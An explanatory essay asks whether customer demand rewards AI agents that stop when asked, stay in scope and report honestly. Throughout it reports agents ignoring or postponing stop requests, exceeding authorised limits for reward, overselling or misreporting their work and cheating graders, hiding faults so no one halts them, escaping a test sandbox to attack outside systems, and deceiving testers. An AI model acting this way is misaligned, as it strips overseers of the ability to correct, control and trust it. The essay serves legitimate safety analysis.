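# Does commercial demand favour AI agents that stop when asked?

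## What a deferential agent is, and how training can work against it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting through software, accounts or machines. For example, an agent can move a file, while a chatbot only describes how to do it. Deference is an agent's general readiness to stop when asked, stay within its task and accept correction from the people entitled to give it. Developers can train the models that agents run on to be more or less deferential. Their choice depends partly on their customers, the organisations and people who pay for agents and decide where to use them.

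Suppose a retailer wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. It gives an agent access to both, tells it to copy the records in batches, and requires a person to approve any deletion. Halfway through, a manager notices that postcodes are arriving garbled and types "stop".

### Asking, staying in scope, stopping

In the retailer's case, "controllable" covers at least three properties, though people tend to talk about them as one. An agent can have any of them without the others.

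When the old records start to look redundant, the agent can delete them, or it can propose the deletion and wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice formally. A robot may act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The action has some value U to the human, which the robot does not know, and switching off is worth zero. If the human approves exactly those actions that help her, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), while deciding alone is worth only the larger of zero and the average of U. Suppose the deletion has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the retailer and a 20% chance of costing it 30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting for a well-informed manager is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she blocks the deletion when it would be harmful. The advantage of asking disappears as the robot becomes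 certain of U, and it can turn negative if the human often decides badly. The basic model also leaves out the value of the manager's time. That time matters in an office, and an agent that asks about every batch will produce needless pauses, meaning stops or requests for approval that the customer, knowing the facts, would not have wanted.

Scope adherence means doing only what the task and the permissions cover. A migration agent that merges some duplicate accounts, or uses an administrator's password to get round a slow connection, has exceeded its scope even if the result is tidy. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) bases its benchmark on 44 real cases of agents overstepping an instruction. Most of the benchmark's triggers are ordinary pressures of delegated work, with no attacker involved, and an overstep counts as a breach whether or not further harm follows.

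An agent is interruptible if it halts promptly and safely on command. Halting at the wrong moment can be unsafe. For example, if the agent freezes after copying a batch but before recording that it has done so, the retailer may end up with duplicate customer records. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the Act leaves open what counts as a safe state. For the migration, a sensible reading is that the agent finishes or undoes the current batch, starts no other, and reports the migration's status.

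In a well-known case from February 2026, two of these behaviours failed at once. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had given an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. Goldman (2026) reported that it had behaved well in a test inbox for weeks. According to Yue's account, quoted by Willison (2026), she told it to "confirm before acting" in her real inbox, then watched it delete her messages. She could not stop it from her phone and ran to her computer. Her explanation, relayed in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, is that the larger inbox overfilled the agent's working memory, and her instruction was lost when the software compressed that memory. This explains the missing confirmation better than it explains the ignored stop messages. Still, the episode looks more like a lost instruction than like resistance, and that difference matters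 for fixing the agent.

Most current models stop when asked most of the time. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models in 63,000 trials by inserting a stop request partway through recorded work sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on sessions from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Models sometimes failed to comply even after verifying the signature. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the halt, explaining that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

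### Who may say "stop"

An agent owes deference only to people with the standing to instruct it. In the retailer's case, the manager speaks for the customer. The developer is responsible for every copy of the model and sets limits that hold for all its customers, though developer and customer can disagree about who may stop what. An end user is whoever works with the agent day to day, such as a clerk who asks it to look up an order while the migration runs. The clerk can cancel his own query but has no authority to halt the migration. The word "stop" in an address field carries no authority.

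Models have trouble telling genuine stop requests from fake ones without help. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5 kept working after 23% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2, but stopped for only one of 32 fake ones hidden in data files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept working after only 4% of the genuine requests, but stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. An agent that stops for any text resembling an order is easy to sabotage, so a low rate of disobedience is not enough to call it deferential.

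### Corrigibility

Suppose the agent does halt on the manager's word. It has shown interruptibility. Corrigibility is a stronger property: a corrigible agent does not resist being stopped, corrected or retrained, even when this costs it the task and nobody is watching. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions, which come out like this for the migration:

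- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to switch it off or alter it. It stops for the manager, and it does nothing to blunt a later retraining by the developer.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive the people in charge. Its progress reports mention the postcodes.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault. If the channel that carries the manager's messages goes down, it raises the alarm.
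- It preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, including through anything it creates. If it has started four helper agents to speed up the copying, they stop too.

An agent might halt every time someone types "stop", yet leave the trouble with the postcodes out of its reports because reports of trouble tend to get jobs stopped. Its manager would then have no reason to give the command. Biyani and colleagues concede that their test would miss this, because an agent that manipulates its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

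Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally define three conditions. Obedience means that the system shuts down with certainty if a person requests it. Vigilance means that the person does request it whenever letting the system continue would be worse than stopping it, and the agent must not undermine this. Caution means that shutting the agent down does no net harm. The migration shows why caution is needed, since an agent that wipes the old database before the new one works can obey every command and still have made "stop" too harmful to use. Carey and Everitt define all three conditions by behaviour and its consequences, whereas Soares and colleagues also care about what the agent attempts. The behavioural definition is easier to test, but an agent that manipulates people about other matters would still meet it, provided the overall result is good enough.

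The gap hardly matters with weak agents. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make a simple program shut down at the press of a button, and that the problem begins only when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it. A simple agent's record of always stopping when asked is therefore weak evidence that a capable agent will do the same.

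### Inside the model and around it

The retailer can also end the migration by cancelling the agent's database password, which leaves the agent no choice. This is an external control, a limit placed around the model, such as permissions, logs or a switch that cuts access. A trained disposition is a tendency that training has put into the model itself. An agent that winds up its batch and reports when asked to stop has such a disposition.

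External controls are old and comparatively cheap. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge"; the challenge is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch. Perez lists several such controls, including revoking an agent's credentials, narrowing its permissions and cutting it off at the chip level. Their great advantage is that they don't depend on the model's cooperation. However, if the retailer cancels the agent's password mid-batch, the agent stops promptly but not necessarily safely, and helper agents with their own passwords keep running.

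Capable agents can also get past the barriers. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. According to Perez, 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A decade earlier, Soares and colleagues had warned against relying on restraint alone and building a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". A careful customer would use both barriers and a deferential agent, but it can install only the barriers itself, because the agent's disposition comes mostly from the developer's training.

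### What training on results does

Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning that rewards the result of a task, regardless of how the agent reached it. For example, an agent attempts many data migrations, a program checks whether all the records arrived, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt scores nothing if the agent halts on command or waits for an approval that never comes. Training rewards attempts in which the agent continues anyway or avoids provoking a halt, so it can teach the agent not to defer even if nobody intended that.

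*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a very simple demonstration of an agent learning to avoid interruption. The agent walks to a goal through a square that interrupts it half the time by freezing it, and it can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the freezing. A2C, a standard algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, another algorithm, ignored it after the researchers adjusted how it recorded overridden moves. The pressure to avoid interruption therefore depends on the training method, but policy-gradient methods, which include A2C and are commonly used to train language-model agents, are not safely interruptible by default.

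*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested whether a small language model (4 billion parameters) would stay within its authorised scope. The model could call an outside service up to a limit stated in its instructions, but exceeding the limit let it do more real work and so earn more reward. It gained reward by breaking the limit in 12.5% of attempts before training and in 70.8% after training on task reward alone. It also did more useful work after training, which makes the problem easy to miss. Subtracting a fixed penalty for any recorded violation reduced these rewarded breaches to zero in the same test. Shen designed the tasks so that cheating would increase reward, and whether the effect grows with model size is untested. Still, the results show that stating a rule clearly does not ensure that a model will follow it when violations don't affect its score.

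Li and Shi (2026) also found, in *RLVP*, that agents trained only on outcomes solved their tasks but broke rules about how to do them on nearly every attempt. Penalising forbidden steps fixed this, but agents that were penalised without any reward for finishing did nothing. This remedy, like the previous one, also needs a program that can detect the violation. It is easy to write one that detects when an agent has exceeded an allowance, but hard to write one that detects a misleading progress report.

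Rewarding the agent for halting does not solve the problem either, as Soares and colleagues showed. Suppose a finished migration earns 1 point, and an honest report carries a 30% chance of a stop. A report that hides the postcodes cuts that chance to 10% but loses 0.05 points for quality if the job continues. If halting earns nothing, honesty earns 0.70 on average and concealment earns 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Concealment scores higher until the reward for halting reaches about 0.78. If the reward is well above 1, the agent gains by alarming the manager into stopping it. As the points lost through manipulation fall, the range of safe rewards shrinks towards a single value, which the developer would have to get right for every job. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead proposes separate rewards, weighted so that deference always outranks the task.

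All of this takes developers effort, and none of it shows up in a count of finished tasks. Companies have clear reasons to want an agent that halts a migration when their manager types "stop". Does their spending encourage developers to build such agents, and strongly enough to offset a training reward that counts only finished migrations?

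## The case that customers reward deference

A company that pays for an agent wants its work done the way it asked, and an agent that ignores "stop" or strays outside its task does that work badly. If customers can tell which agents defer and can buy from someone else, developers will make money on agents that defer and lose money on those that don't. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require anyone in the industry to be public-spirited.

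### The robot that cooks the cat

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the argument several times with the same story. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a domestic robot looking after hungry children while their parent works late. The fridge is empty, so the robot cooks the family's cat, because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. Within hours the world's media are reporting on deranged robots, and the story ends with the whole domestic-robot industry out of business.

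The robot could have saved the cat by phoning the parent to ask. Russell thinks machines that ask will also sell because they can do more. A machine with a fixed objective suits only jobs whose goal someone can specify completely, while one that asks permission, makes trial runs and accepts correction can also take on other jobs, probably including most housework and most office work. He therefore sees "strong economic incentives to develop AI systems that defer to humans". In *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*, a short piece for TIME, he even predicted that moral philosophy would become a key industry sector.

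Russell also used the cat example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* in 2016, alongside a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee. That robot has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Russell's remedy is to make both robots uncertain about human values, an idea from *The Off-Switch Game*, which he co-wrote. But a manufacturer could satisfy every cat owner more cheaply by training its robot never to touch pets, and that robot would sell even though it might still disable its off switch.

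The story is also odd as an argument about competition, because the careless manufacturer ruins the market for its careful rivals too. Russell infers that all of them have a reason to form safety consortia and enforce standards. He points to the Partnership on AI, whose members included nearly all the leading technology companies, and expects the incentive to strengthen as AI improves. But the shared risk gives each manufacturer a stronger reason to police the others than to police itself. If ten manufacturers share the market equally and one ruins it by skipping careful testing, that manufacturer saves the whole cost of the testing but bears only a tenth of the lost sales.

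According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The committee thinks these incidents have damaged trust, and that AI will not spread through the British economy without it. The committee still wants AI to spread, and the industry has so far survived the incidents.

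Russell does not rely on the incentive. About a page after the cat example, he writes that the first company to release a fully autonomous car would gain customers and use their data to improve the car, while ride-hailing companies without one would quickly fail. In that race, he says, careful engineering seems to matter less than flashy demonstrations and early launches. His next chapter opens by listing economic incentives among the things that "are not enough", then moves on to mathematical proof.

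### From chatbots to agents

In *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, Belfield (2023), then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that safety gave OpenAI a competitive advantage, since "you can't make money if you've had to take your language model down". Belfield recalls that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after releasing it, because it had made racist statements. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days in November 2022, when people showed that it was inventing academic papers. ChatGPT, by contrast, passed 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work for its successor, GPT-4, and reported that the new model was 82% less likely than the old one to answer requests for disallowed content.

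The comparison is suggestive but loose. Belfield mentions two other advantages ChatGPT had, a good interface and word of mouth. The 82% comes from OpenAI's own tests. The failures also happened in public, where anyone could post a screenshot. None of these chatbots could move a file or spend money.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot may be the most useful of Belfield's cases. It declared its love for a journalist and then threatened the same journalist. Microsoft responded by capping the number of messages in a conversation, and the product stayed on the market. Commercial pressure worked quickly there, but part of the result was an external control. Belfield also notes that safety training can make a model overcautious, so that it refuses or hedges when it should answer. Agents have a similar problem when they pause needlessly.

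Customers have a more direct reason to care about how agents behave than about how chatbots behave, because a rude chatbot embarrasses its developer, while an agent that deletes a retailer's order history harms the retailer. Developers hope to earn much of their money from agents that do office work for businesses, which gain little from software that is merely engaging. Deference also benefits the buyer, unlike ethical labels such as fair trade, which benefit strangers and shift purchases only a little. Improving deference may be fairly cheap, too. Developers have spent heavily for years on making models more capable and less expensive to run, so most of the easy gains there are gone, while modest work on following instructions might still make agents much more useful.

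Some people extend this reasoning to far more powerful systems. Companies that ignore what customers want generally lose them to competitors, and the law constrains AI companies as it does others. Customers and regulators already influence how commercial models behave. If AI improves gradually, with no single system different in kind from all earlier ones, it is hard to say when that influence would end. They argue that the market would therefore matter more than the personal values of the people who run AI companies.

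This argument makes a large assumption, which its more careful supporters state openly, that developers know how to build what customers want. Customers can choose the more deferential of two existing agents, but not one that nobody knows how to train. Customers also have less influence if training a leading model costs so much that only two or three companies can do it, or if a government takes over development.

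A bolder version of the argument is that disobedience makes an agent less valuable, so commercial pressure will either fix it or push developers to try very hard and fail publicly. A public failure would still be somewhat useful, since customers and governments would learn from it that the problem is difficult. One objection is that customers punish only the disobedience they detect.

Distrust may already be holding sales back. Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns on AI risk at the Future of Life Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the main barrier to wider adoption of AI systems is that "people simply don't trust them". In the testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he blames the attempt to build one system that does everything and replaces a human worker. He would prefer tools built and tested for one purpose. That is a reasonable response to distrust, but it complicates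 the commercial argument, because a wary retailer might buy a narrow data-migration tool or nothing at all, and neither choice gives a developer a commercial reason to make a general agent corrigible.

### Permission to deploy

Safety could increase sales, and it could also help a developer get the permission it needs from society to release a very powerful agent. Some people who make the commercial case put more weight on this permission than on customers' preferences.

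On this argument, public alarm will grow as AI becomes more capable, and boards, employees, journalists and governments would all press developers for assurances. A drug company cannot get a medicine approved by promising that it is probably safe, and a developer would be unlikely to satisfy people by promising that its system will probably stay under control. Capability would no longer be the bottleneck, and a developer that could prove its system controllable to outsiders' satisfaction could sell while its rivals waited. Even if there is only an even chance that sales will require such proof, a method of providing it is worth about half the earnings that depend on it.

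This argument gives corrigibility more support than the retailer's purchase does. The retailer asks whether the agent will do the job, while a regulator can ask how it behaves when nobody is watching and demand evidence that no single customer would pay to collect. However, the pressure comes from politics, so it does not show that customers reward deference. It could also be erratic. The argument's proponents compare the reaction they expect with the response to covid, which was intense and often badly aimed. Regulators reacting that way could hold up safe agents and let through dangerous ones with good paperwork.

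### What the economics of safe products adds

Economists worked out long ago when markets make products safer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies that work to AI companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote it while all three were at OpenAI.

Suppose a company and its buyers both know how dangerous its product is, whether the buyers learn this before they buy or from what happens afterwards. Buyers who care about safety will refuse the dangerous product or pay less for it. If the company sells it anyway, it loses its reputation and some later sales, and it may face lawsuits and stricter rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years will therefore treat their losses partly as its own. With perfect information and a market that works well, companies spend as much on safety as is best for society.

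Real markets fall short of that, so Askell and colleagues name three incentives that together keep products safe: market forces, liability law, and regulation by government or by the industry itself. In the retailer's case, market forces apply when the retailer cancels its contract after a bad migration, liability applies when a shopper whose address leaked sues for damages, and regulation applies when a rule requires the developer to show, before any sale, that the agent can halt safely.

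They think all three apply to AI, but more weakly than in other industries. Buyers can't inspect a neural network any more than they can inspect aviation software. They could wait and see which systems fail, but some failures are irreversible. The developer may not know the risk either, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety in good faith. Regulators also have difficulty judging the risk, and companies can move abroad to escape them.

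Much of the harm may also fall on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. Defective brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. A biased program for assessing defendants before trial harms the accused, not the institution that bought the program. Economists call such harm an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. A big enough disaster could also cost more than the developer or its insurer can pay, and any further damage would add nothing to the developer's costs.

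Askell and colleagues then consider the effect of competition. Safety work takes time, so if most of the reward goes to whoever is first, each company gains by doing a little less of it. Its rivals fall behind and cut their own safety work to catch up. They may all finish in the same order as they would have anyway, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also gain from being early, yet they do not generally race like this. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together set a minimum standard of safety for medicines.

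The paper's analysis is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that arriving first brings a real advantage, though it acknowledges research suggesting that latecomers often do better. It also treats companies as if they cared only about profit, though it doesn't accept that they do. The paper is seven years old and found little regulation aimed at AI, whereas the EU now has its AI Act. Even so, the comparison with medicines weakens the case that customers alone will make AI safe, since patients never made drugs safe simply by choosing between them. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, an opinion piece in favour of the commercial approach, also concedes that the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned systems, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions".

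### A customer's sum

The value of deference to one customer depends on how often the agent's runs go wrong and how much money stopping them saves. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the retailer now uses its agent for orders, refunds and stock, and runs it 10,000 times a month. One run in 1,000 goes wrong, or ten a month. A bad run costs $50,000 if the agent carries on to the end, and $1,000 if it stops when told to or pauses to ask.

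| Monthly cost of the ten bad runs | Agent stops in 90% of them | Agent stops in 99% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped runs, at $1,000 each | 9 runs: $9,000 | 9.9 runs: $9,900 |
| Unstopped runs, at $50,000 each | 1 run: $50,000 | 0.1 runs: $5,000 |
| Total | $59,000 | $14,900 |

The commercial case for deference looks very strong in this example. The more deferential agent saves the retailer $44,100 a month, or $4.41 a run, so the retailer should be willing to pay up to that much extra for it. A developer with 1,000 similar customers could compete for as much as $44.1 million a month, and it has to train the disposition only once because every customer runs a copy of the same model.

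Now suppose that the more deferential agent also pauses more often when nothing is wrong, and that each needless pause costs $20 of somebody's time. The saving pays for 2,205 of them. Once the agent needlessly pauses in about 22% of runs (on top of any needless pauses the old agent made), the gain is gone. In general, the break-even share of runs is

p × Δs × (L − l) / c

where p is the chance that a run goes wrong, Δs is the increase in the chance that the agent stops, L and l are the costs of an unstopped and a stopped bad run, and c is the cost of a needless pause. Here that is 0.001 × 0.09 × 49,000 / 20 = 0.2205. The number of runs cancels out, so a small shop with the same risks would reach the same figure.

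A 22% allowance is generous, but it falls to 2.2% if only one run in 10,000 goes wrong. It falls by the same amount if a pause costs $200, perhaps because the agent stops at six in the evening and nobody answers until morning. A cautious agent is therefore good value for risky work but a nuisance for routine work, so the same retailer may want both cautious and less cautious agents.

The customer also gains less from each improvement as the agent gets better. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% is worth $44,100 a month, but going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only $4,410, and an agent that never failed to stop would save $4,900 a month more than the 99% agent. Recent models are already close to this range. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, they obeyed a verifiable stop request in roughly 96% to 99% of trials. The two percentages are not quite the same, because those trials always included a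 request, whereas in an office someone first has to notice the problem. Still, this retailer may already have much of the reliability it would pay for. If an agent is capable enough to do serious harm to outsiders, its remaining failures could matter far more to them than $4,900 a month.

### Five conditions

The calculation comes out in favour of deference because of unstated assumptions about the retailer and its agent. The argument works in general only if five conditions hold.

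1. An outside customer can refuse to buy. The retailer has no such power if every developer's agent behaves alike, or if changing supplier costs more than it would save. A developer that keeps an agent for its own research has no outside customer at all.

2. Customers notice the failures. The 90% agent causes one unstopped failure a month on average, but if failures strike independently, it still has a 37% chance of getting through a month's trial without any. And that is for failures that announce themselves with a $50,000 bill. If the agent leaves a fault out of its report, the retailer may have nothing to count.

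3. The loss falls on the customer or returns to the developer. Suppose that $40,000 of each $50,000 loss falls on shoppers whose details leak and who never sue. The 99% agent then saves the retailer only $8,100 a month, and needless pauses in about 4% of runs cancel the gain. Damages or a lost reputation could put the missing $40,000 back into somebody's accounts.

4. Stopping costs less than carrying on. A halt that leaves two half-matched databases can be worse than the fault that prompted it. An agent that asks about every refund may cost more in staff time than it prevents in losses.

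5. The customer wants the same stop that wider safety needs. The retailer will pay for an agent that halts when its manager says so. Wider safety also needs the agent to accept retraining by its developer, and to stop when its work is profitable for the retailer but harmful to other people. An agent that halted on the developer's orders in the week before Christmas, with sales going well, would probably strike the retailer as defective.

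## The case that customers reward only the deference they can see

A retailer can reward an agent for stopping only if it knows when the agent failed to stop, and it can pay extra for honest reports only if it can tell which reports are honest. Critics of the commercial argument think it fails on this point. They argue that customers push developers to build agents that appear to do what customers want, which is nearly the same as doing it when the agent is weak but may not be when the agent is capable.

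Some of these critics accept most of what Belfield says about chatbots. They expect developers to spend heavily on preventing another embarrassment like Bing's, but they doubt that customers will ever pay for research on models that deceive their testers. Since research that sells products is the least likely to be neglected, they advise people who worry about AI to work on the rest. That advice could be right even if the commercial argument is mostly right, because it concerns where extra effort would matter.

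In their sharpest example, an agent works out how a bank's fraud-detection system makes its decisions and, although nobody asked it to, uses this knowledge to get dishonest transactions approved. The customer sees only that payments go through more smoothly, and is pleased. Meanwhile, the agent has learned where the financial system's blind spots are. Disobedience lowers an agent's market value only if someone detects it and it soon costs the customer money, and in this case the market might reward it.

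The example involves both concealment and harm to an outsider, the bank. Many companies would be horrified to learn what their agent was doing, because the bank would take legal action against them, but they would have to find out first.

### What noticing is worth

In the retailer's sum, an agent that stopped in 99% of bad runs saved $44,100 a month compared with one that stopped in 90%. That assumed that somebody, or the agent itself, always noticed the trouble in time. Suppose this happens in only 5% of bad runs. Of the ten bad runs a month, only half a run on average now gives either agent an occasion to stop, and the saving falls to

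0.5 × 0.09 × $49,000 = $2,205.

Needless pauses in about 1.1% of runs would now cancel the benefit of an agent that stops when asked, compared with 22% before. Each unstopped run still costs the retailer $50,000, but the retailer rarely knows to give the stop command, so it gains little by paying for an agent that obeys it.

The retailer would get far more from an agent that reported its own problems without being asked. If candid reports raised the share of bad runs noticed in time from 5% to 50%, even the 90% agent would save another $198,450 a month. That saving would be a large commercial incentive for honesty if the retailer could tell which agent was candid. But the candid agent brings five bad runs a month to the manager's attention while its rival brings one every two months, so a manager who compared them by the number of problems they reported would buy the less candid agent by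 mistake.

The $50,000 bills eventually arrive, and a retailer that traced them to the agent would correct its mistake. Better monitoring would also restore the commercial pressure on developers over the failures it detects. The objection is strongest for losses that nobody ever traces.

### Reports that look better than the work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described agents rather like the less candid one. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* rests mainly on his own work with Anthropic's models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On tasks that were large or hard to check, the models oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

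In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted at various points. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones and could not be interrupted. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent presented the old code as a feature, kept for "backward compatibility". Another agent ran a script to set up new computers, saw error messages showing that the script had failed, and told him the job was done.

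Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its larger working memory. He saw it cheat much more, though he had also begun to give it harder tasks. On some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time. He once had it merge several solutions and describe how they differed. It did not mention that one of them scored well only by cheating, and he wasted time on the merged version. When he asked, the agent immediately told him that the solution cheated.

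Opus 4.5 would typically admit that it had not finished if he asked it directly, and he says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way. His own account is slightly at odds with this, because an agent he had set up to exit only after stating that it had completed a checklist sometimes made that statement falsely. For customers, this means the summary they get without asking is misleading, though they could often learn the truth by asking directly.

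Having a second AI review the work helped, but the reviewers were easily fooled. Runs in which the agent cheated and exaggerated got less done but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. A business that chose its agents by such ratings would be paying for the appearance of progress. Anthropic's published assessments had also led him to expect better-behaved models. He attributes the gap partly to his own unusual use and partly to the company tuning its models to its own measures, and he suspects that commercial incentives to understate problems may have contributed.

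His use is unusual because he often leaves agents to run unsupervised for long periods, on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see much less of this. He also concedes that it is often hard to tell misalignment from inability. He guesses that training rewarded a jumble of habits that made work look finished, because hard-to-check tasks were graded poorly, and he doesn't suspect sabotage.

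Ordinary users see some of it too. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which Greenblatt's post inspired, used an AI judge to read thousands of real coding sessions. In 34.7% of the public sessions, the agent described its work more favourably than its own records supported. Transluce rated 1.8% of the sessions severe, for example because the agent had invented test results or covered for an untested change to a live system. In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%, so the rates depend heavily on who is using the agent and for what. The judge also had trouble with lies of omission, because it had to check a whole session to confirm that something was missing. Partly for that reason, Transluce did not try to measure laziness. Its count is therefore least reliable for the failures that customers would be least likely to notice.

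### Are the failures going away?

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problems he describes would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. These estimates are for tasks like his own that are as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He expects quick progress on the problems that are easy to notice and measure, because they interfere with commercial uses and AI companies' own research. But he thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

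Greenblatt's forecast covers the year to April 2027. The largest study of real sessions ends where that year begins, so it shows the trend Greenblatt was extrapolating from. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, and counted a failure whenever a programmer objected to something the agent had done. Failures per message declined from February 2025 onwards. Breaches of instructions and inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work made up a growing share of the remaining failures, while misdiagnoses and faulty code made up a shrinking share.

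Tang and colleagues suggest that developers are fixing the failures that are easiest to measure, which would explain this pattern. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a growing share of a falling total need not mean more false reports. Some of the overall decline may also come from a shift in use towards command-line agents, which draw fewer objections per message. When the researchers analysed command-line agents and those built into programming editors separately, broken instructions still rose significantly in both groups, but the rise in inaccurate reports was no longer statistically significant in either.

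The study also leaves out every failure that a programmer missed or fixed without comment. Among the problems that the record shows being resolved, the programmer had to push back in 91% of cases, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%. Much of the safety comes from programmers who watch closely, and they will presumably provide less of it as they hand over longer jobs.

More recently, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, on tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model almost never cheated on most of the tasks, and its average cheating rate was about 10%. The next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about three times as often. The few recorded cases at first looked like errors by the grading program, because Fable 5.2's explanations were so reasonable. In fact, Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own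 solutions, giving numbers that differed slightly but materially from those in its code. Overall, peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lied, exaggerated and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they fit the second view well, because blatant cheating fell sharply while the kind that nearly fooled an experienced tester did not. Progress on honesty has also been uneven. Anthropic found an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, less honest under pressure than its other recent models because it more often followed standing instructions to say things it knew were false. The business that deploys a model usually writes the model's standing instructions, so it might regard this failure as good service.

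On this evidence, the optimistic half of Greenblatt's forecast is on course to be right about conspicuous failures. It is too early to say whether it will be right about less noticeable ones, but the signs there are worse.

### Misaligned and still worth buying

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) accepts the commercial argument's point that customers would not buy a robot that cooks cats. He also expects even a reckless company to test a product before releasing it.

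Carlsmith worries about misaligned systems that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". He calls a system misaligned if, in some situations, it would seek power in ways that nobody intended. Such a system can follow instructions well in every situation that its developer tests and in nearly all of those that its customers meet. People deploy it because this ability to behave well makes it useful. Carlsmith thinks such systems may be much easier to build than systems that would behave well in every situation they might face.

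He compares them to a laboratory of chimpanzees bred to be cleverer than people, who will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about being helpful, and would take power if that got them more food. But it would be hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic. A company buying such a system may suspect that it will misbehave one day, but still expect to profit from it in the meantime or trust itself to contain the damage.

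Deception makes the problem worse. A capable system with its own long-term aims would understand what its testers wanted to see and have a reason to show it to them. Penalising the lies that testers catch could then teach the system to avoid only the lies they would catch. Carlsmith therefore expects fewer visible warnings as systems become more capable, whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem. For such systems, a falling rate of reported failures could reflect either better behaviour or better concealment, though a customer would naturally read it as improvement.

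Greenblatt reports nothing that amounts to this. His agents were sloppy and evasive but showed no sign of a plan. He does see how such behaviour could lead to planned deception, though. Developers choose training methods partly by how well the resulting models behave in use. Many of those methods also reward tricks, so the choice favours models that use tricks in training but not with customers. An agent that had merely learned to tell the two situations apart would pass this selection, and so would one that was concealing long-term aims. Customers have good reason to want the tricks gone from their own work. As *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* points out, an agent that used them there would waste vast amounts of time and money on strategies that are useless outside training. Customers therefore pay for better behaviour in their own work, which does not specifically reward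 better behaviour elsewhere.

A failure may also never reach customers. During security tests, Claude models attacked real systems outside the test. Anthropic judges in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. If that is correct, it is reassuring for customers, but it also means that few of them have a commercial reason to pay for a repair.

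### Do repairs reach the failures nobody sees?

The best reply to this argument is that developers train general habits rather than repair failures one at a time. Customers use agents for so many kinds of jobs that no developer could patch every way an agent might oversell its work, and it is cheaper to train a general habit of honest reporting. An agent with that habit will mention the failed script that its user would have discovered anyway, but also the fault that nobody would ever have found. Demand for the deference customers can see would then also produce deference they cannot see.

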